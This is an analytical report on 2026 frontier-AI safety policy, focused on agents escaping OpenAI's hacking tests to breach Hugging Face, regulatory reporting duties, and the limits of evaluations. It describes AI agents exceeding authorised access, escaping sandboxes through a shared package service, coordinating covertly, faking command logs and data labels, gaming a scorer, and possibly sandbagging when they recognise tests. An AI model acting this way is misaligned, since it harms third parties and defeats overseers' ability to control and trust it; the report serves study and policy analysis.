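On 18 August, the Astra work that fell short and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were both still on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had designed new monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait as long as it took to bring the training runs up to standard (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten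 AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began its general release two days later. The company's framework permits the release of a Critical model once OpenAI considers the safeguards good enough. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it the same day to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

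It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. The framework requires a full halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI's announcements describe a partial pause. OpenAI could reply that it introduced stricter requirements in August, before the designation, and that its September announcement included the safeguards required at this level. This defence is reasonable, because stopping the remaining work would have added little safety if that work already met an adequate standard.

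The timing of the standard is the weaker part of OpenAI's case. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Astra then reached Critical under the old version, so OpenAI worked out what the level required while preparing to release the model.

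Because of an uncertain test result, OpenAI paused work that its staff wanted to do, although no US law required it to.

### Safety reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since added safety reviews that a model must pass to advance from one stage to the next. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

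During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment, because that is when it knows least about how the model will behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. Once employees use a model for practical work, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. It now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

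Stage reviews address a problem with thresholds, since a model can become riskier without becoming more capable. A coding model may score the same after staff connect it to the company's main systems as it did in a sealed environment, but it can do far more damage. According to the November post, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's decisions, which is less firm than its role in the 2025 framework.

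A containment failure can also lead a developer to pause work. On 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. Although the model had not crossed a new capability threshold, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI also built a control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

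### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

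Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good.

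The promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that case, even though the pressure to cut corners would be strongest then. The promises also do not cover a model that could help create a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research. Anthropic would have to apply its existing misuse protections to more uses of that model, but it would not have to stop training.

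Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It also considers lists of required controls for future models too rigid and prefers to ask what a developer should be able to prove about the risk.

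The argument is strongest against a long pause by one company in a close race, and less convincing against short pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and still released Astra in September. Anthropic may have been worried about much longer delays, since nobody knows how to meet its strictest recommendations. But the old commitment was also valuable because it required a sacrifice. A promise that lapses when competitors catch up gives the public little protection from the effects of competition.

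After version 3.0, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the current text, it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic has therefore not ruled out pauses, but a company is free to pause without any policy, so the clarification does not replace the old trigger.

Critics also have reason to question the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This history is equally consistent with the charge that the company relaxed a rule as it came close to applying and with Anthropic's claim that experience had shown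 the rule did not work well. It is unclear from the record which reason mattered more.

### Other changes to the triggers

Anthropic's earlier revisions raise the same question on a smaller scale. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of better tests. The delay was minor and the explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was able to change a deadline it had missed.

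In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the meaning of its research threshold. If AI tools greatly sped up research but a chip shortage offset the gain, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is sensible, but AI might by then be doing much of the company's research, and the threshold for misaligned systems would have to cover the risk of sabotage.

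In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities tracked under its safety framework. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address the risk by banning political manipulation and investigating influence operations. The critical essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that OpenAI is still responsible even though a wider response from society is needed. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own policy.

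The second version of the framework was stricter in other respects. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version's attention to misalignment during internal use as much better than the first version's single sentence on alignment. The post mainly criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which lets the company satisfy the rule with weak evidence.

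OpenAI's framework needs expert staff to run tests and question the results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that does this work in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

### Which promises the law can enforce

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under state law, but a company's best-known policy may be a different document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. Its separate Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents.

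A company that broke a promise in its voluntary policy would therefore break California's law only if the promise also appeared in its legal framework. Companies have a defensible reason to keep the two separate, because they might promise less if a regulator could fine them for any ambitious goal they missed. But this separation means that a commitment to pause may be enforceable only by the company that made it.

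About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, for example, but would not judge whether the company was right to keep training the model.

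## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to release. The test ran on OpenAI's own network, a setting that the EU's AI Act largely exempts and California's law barely regulates, but it harmed a company that was not involved.

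### A test with the product safeguards off

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. The other was an internal research model of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

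Both models ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in OpenAI's products. This is normal for this kind of test, because a filter would hide what the model can do. The models also ran without the products' system prompts (standing instructions, some of which tell a model to stay within bounds) and without automatic review of risky actions. It is less clear that the test had to omit these, since a reviewer could have blocked attacks on outside companies while still letting an agent attack its assigned target. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its usual product software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold.

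OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer without direct internet access, and had no approved way to contact agents on other tasks. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and agents used it to pass messages and reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

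Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but went ahead.

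### What the agents reached

The agents got in by combining login credentials already exposed on the internet with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran commands on 41 production servers, took more credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

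Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. That limited the damage, since a corrupted public model could have spread to many other companies. The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack.

From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A different internal model took part in this activity. It came from the same family as Astra, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages.

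### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the scans to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
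| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package service | The security team, though the leaders of the response do not know how agents have been communicating |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
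| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several of them and failing to act. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June entry is the most damaging because staff had by then connected the network scans, the test and the message board, but the run continued.

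Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and read over a thousand transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier training incidents. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, though METR stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free model access. Hugging Face's disclosure is a useful check because the company wrote it before it knew who was responsible, and it agrees with OpenAI's account on how the intruders got in and what they took.

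### Testing, deployment or neither

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's evaluation runs of its models and were not doing the company's work, although a few employees also used the research model for internal research. The break-in therefore did not arise from an internal deployment as Kwon and Casper define it, because their definition requires useful work. It was not real-world testing under the AI Act either, since OpenAI never meant the agents to act outside the laboratory.

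Article 2(8) of the Act excludes testing on a model before it reaches the market. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Act would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This is a sensible policy, though it is hard to find in the text. Under Article 2, the Act applies if a company has supplied or used a system in the Union, or if somebody there uses the system's output, and an escape is none of these in the ordinary sense. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

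Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement called the research model "an even more capable pre-release" model. The August report called it a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If the duty to manage risks during development becomes enforceable only when a model reaches the market, OpenAI might never owe that duty for a prototype.

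The AI Office would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion for testing ends when a model reaches the market, and the duties on general-purpose models last throughout the lifecycle. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI could argue that the version it sold had safeguards that the tested version lacked. But the Act regulates the model, and switching off a filter does not obviously create a new, unreleased model. This argument is an inference from the Act's wording, and it covers only what the GPT-5.6 agents did, which was the smaller part of the break-in.

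### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

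Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it arguable that the definition did not cover even this break-in, although they cite Bastians and Herbosch's article for that view. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the case for reporting would have to rest on harm to property or on fundamental rights, for example if the agents had taken personal data that EU law protects. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer or partner data.

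Whichever reading of the July incident is right, the definition makes the duty to report depend largely on what the agents happen to find. If the same agents had escaped in the same way and found a server with nothing valuable on it, the provider would have learned just as much about the danger but probably would have had no duty to report it. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would remove much of the doubt, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

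OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. It also filed a serious incident report about a separate case in which its agents had filled a dormant German wiki with messages. In a blog post for a training company, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit the wiki case into any part of the definition of a serious incident. A company might report such a case anyway because, under the Code of Practice, doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more. The Commission did not say when the wiki report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the case without undue delay.

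The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Signatories must consider them when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework or update a Model Report. But Hennis explains that the reporting commitment applies only to serious incidents. OpenAI's discoveries in late June and early July look like near misses. If the Code applied to those models, OpenAI should have considered what the discoveries implied about risk, but it did not necessarily have to tell the AI Office.

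The Commission has been drafting separate guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) says the draft assumed that one system causes each incident, and calls for it to cover harm that emerges when several systems interact. Although this guidance would not have governed a general-purpose model, the break-in supports the paper's point. Agents shared credentials and divided up the work, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone.

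### Reporting under California's law

SB 53 was already in force in July. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, but only deception could plausibly cover the break-in, because the others require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

Some agents were deceptive during the test. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. The law's exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" probably would not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, while the law is about deception that subverts a developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI found little sign that agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and reported that the tampering it saw did not affect the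 logs its graders and monitors ultimately used.

The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California could point to OpenAI's own description of the break-in as a "warning shot" that showed agents could evade technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody had ordered. OpenAI could reply that nothing close to a catastrophe happened. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought the break-in did not seem to qualify under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the standard. That seems right, though the argument from deception is stronger than either source suggests.

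The doubt made little practical difference here because OpenAI told the public the day after it found the connection, within the 15 days California's law allows. It mattered more for the events of May and June, which California had no clear right to be told about. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline but would not have helped, because it uses essentially the same definition.

### What OpenAI's policy required

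As of July 2026, no OpenAI model had received the Critical rating that requires full safeguards during development. The research model's performance suggests it was High in cyber. If so, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to protect it from theft but did not clearly require safeguards against its behaviour during a test. The misalignment safeguards at that level apply to large-scale internal use. Running tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but "internal use" more naturally means using a model for work than testing it.

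OpenAI's monitoring followed the same division. Before July, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less closely during research runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the system it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after improving the monitor to recognise what had happened.

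OpenAI staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had confirmed a real problem but let the run continue. The company also extended alignment tests to models it uses only internally.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI had withdrawn another unreleased model after a problem during internal use. Transformer reports that the model, built for long tasks and known for its mathematical results, ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use, but did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the event. The state laws' provisions on internal use fit this case much better than they fit the Hugging Face test, though they did not require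 OpenAI to withdraw the model.

Anthropic's incidents also happened during evaluations. On 30 July the company disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations because someone had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). OpenAI's agents had to get around a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. The AI Act's exclusion for testing does not distinguish between the two cases, and outside organisations were hacked in both.

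An outside laboratory was running the test when Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. California and New York exempt access for evaluation, so the test would not have required a transparency report. It is also unclear who should report such an incident, since the laboratory sees it first but the developer has the legal duties. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said that agents from Meta and independent evaluators, among others, caused similar incidents.

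The research model that got limited internet access on 20 September was still in training, like the agents that first used the message board in May. OpenAI had tightened its networks after July, but the model still got outside them, and this time the company stopped the run.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

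### What regulators did next

On 2 August, three weeks after the break-in, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

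AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that by 9 October the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions specifically about the incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, and also about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

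Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, learned about its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, and a strict reporting deadline cannot help with incidents that a company has not noticed.

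In early December, a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some news reports called these requests an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. They also suggested that the Commission might deal with the exemption for research by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the Act's duties covered the research.

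An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Several US states are also investigating, according to Virkkunen.

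A criminal case looks unlikely. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta say no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

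### Whether better engineering would have been enough

The security researcher Dan Guido called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The newsletter AI Central, which quotes him, argues that the rules proposed afterwards would not have fixed the failure. A legal duty of care, outside audits and evaluators based inside companies do not tell a developer how to build a sandbox, maintain shared software or run a hacking test. AI Central also suspects that large developers favour such rules because they can afford them more easily than makers of open models can.

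Much of the evidence supports the view that these were engineering failures. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same login to the package service and had not expected agents to reach one another through it. Anthropic made a simpler mistake. Neither company needed a new law to learn that a test environment should be properly isolated.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One reason appears in OpenAI's own analysis, which found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts because they produced correct answers. A stronger sandbox would contain such a model but not remove the behaviour, which could reappear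 when the company or its customers gave the model real access.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. Such investigations could find engineering mistakes as well as training faults, which would address part of AI Central's objection.

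AI Central is right that a statute is a poor place to specify a sandbox. But letting the 27 June run continue was a failure of judgement and escalation, which rules in other dangerous industries routinely address. A duty to report near misses could have applied by 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the package service. A regulator might not have understood the report before testing resumed two days later, but having to write it could have led staff to review earlier records, which showed agents already using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

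## Why a test result may not hold in use

Rules with capability thresholds assume that a model will behave in use much as it did in testing. Two tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 show why that assumption is risky. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that neither model was supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the infrastructure in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in a different hacking exercise that Astra attacked systems outside the exercise far more often than Sol.

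### AISI's test of Astra

AISI simulated a difficult security challenge in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The models could not reach any real system, because other language models generated the response to every command. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

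AISI had switched off Astra's classifiers, the programs that screen a model's activity and block dangerous behaviour, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the public version would complete such an attack. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to stop this behaviour, and few customers ask a model to break into systems. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. In earlier AISI results that OpenAI published in its system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

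The simulation also had no person who could refuse permission. Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval. An attentive user could have stopped it, but many people leave agents to work unattended.

The result matters most where classifiers are missing or fail, because a classifier blocks an attack without changing the model's tendency to attempt one. AISI had already seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

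OpenAI's test and AISI's probably ranked the models differently because they offered different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI planted only two services, and it acknowledges that a score of zero there is limited evidence about other tasks. Astra's lead shrinks in broader tests. In simulated office work with the default instructions, 3.0% of Astra's runs had harmful outcomes, against 8.0% of Sol's. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this pattern as a sign that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the cause, and calls it difficult to explain any other way. That goes too far, because a model can reach zero more easily on a narrow test than on a broad one, and OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to target the planted flags.

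### Safeguards, tools and computing power

Refusals and filters hide what a model can do, and they may not stop a skilled attacker. AISI tries to match what a capable human attacker could do, so it has switched off classifiers and given agents internet access. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for generating jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards), and the method worked against the best-defended systems. A test with every safeguard on would show what an ordinary user can get today, but that could change as soon as somebody found a new jailbreak.

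The public version can also be more capable than the tested one, because customers may give it more time, money or tools. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). If AISI had stopped each run at 40 hours, it would have counted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

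AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, since a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. In other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The models had no safeguards, no security team responded, some Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. One result can therefore understate a model's abilities and overstate the danger from its public version.

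A test result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Allowing several attempts is often fairer, because a user can usually try again and keep the best answer. A company that set its threshold between the two scores could find the same model above or below it, depending on how many attempts it counted.

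Tools can change how a model handles harmful requests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that, in pilot tests, Anthropic's model gave detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas when it operated a graphical interface. Some kinds of misuse in these tests were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so text-only tests could have missed the problem in two successive models.

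### Single questions and long conversations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, including tests that check whether a model refuses a single question. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that people usually extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

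Anthropic recommends testing a model in conversation with a second model that plays the user. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, which is a much stricter standard than a single-question test. If a model gave a bad reply 1% of the time, and each reply were independent, about 18% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply.

A model could also score well on refusal rates by refusing every question about suicide, yet still fail a person in crisis. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also says that automated graders can pass a dangerous response because the response includes a warning, and recommends checking the graders against human experts. Longer simulations cost more per run, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to run fewer tests to make them more realistic.

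### Rare failures among millions of uses

Even a realistic test can miss a rare failure. Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times, independently, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the evaluators can rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.3%, ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

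The true failure rate could be far lower, or zero. But showing that it is very low takes many runs, because the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. Evaluators would need about three million clean runs to rule out more than one failure per million uses. This calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use, and a thousand variations on one prompt would reveal much less.

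Apollo Research's test of Astra shows how a small sample can miss rare behavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

To test Astra in conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. A monitor flagged 34 responses (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. At that rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 flags. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging internal use than public release, because customers do different work from its staff.

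Most safety tests deliberately use hard cases, so their failure rates may be much higher than in everyday use. Attackers, however, look for hard cases and keep trying. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, instructions hidden in outside material led Astra to take harmful actions in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios when attackers had 15 attempts at each. A low failure rate per attempt gives less protection against someone who can easily repeat the attack.

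### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined its effects in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, then measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

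However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

Newer models often mention being tested. At one reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI reported even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

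These figures cover only what a model writes down. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has accepted that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Outside evaluators also don't always have full access to the reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had it for three Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

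A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. It may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and so appear below a capability threshold. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging. Its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain this pattern, so the suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss.

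Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be simulated, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks. But a model can mistake a real system for part of a test. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine during an exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. When Anthropic later questioned the model, it always described the machine as part of the exercise.

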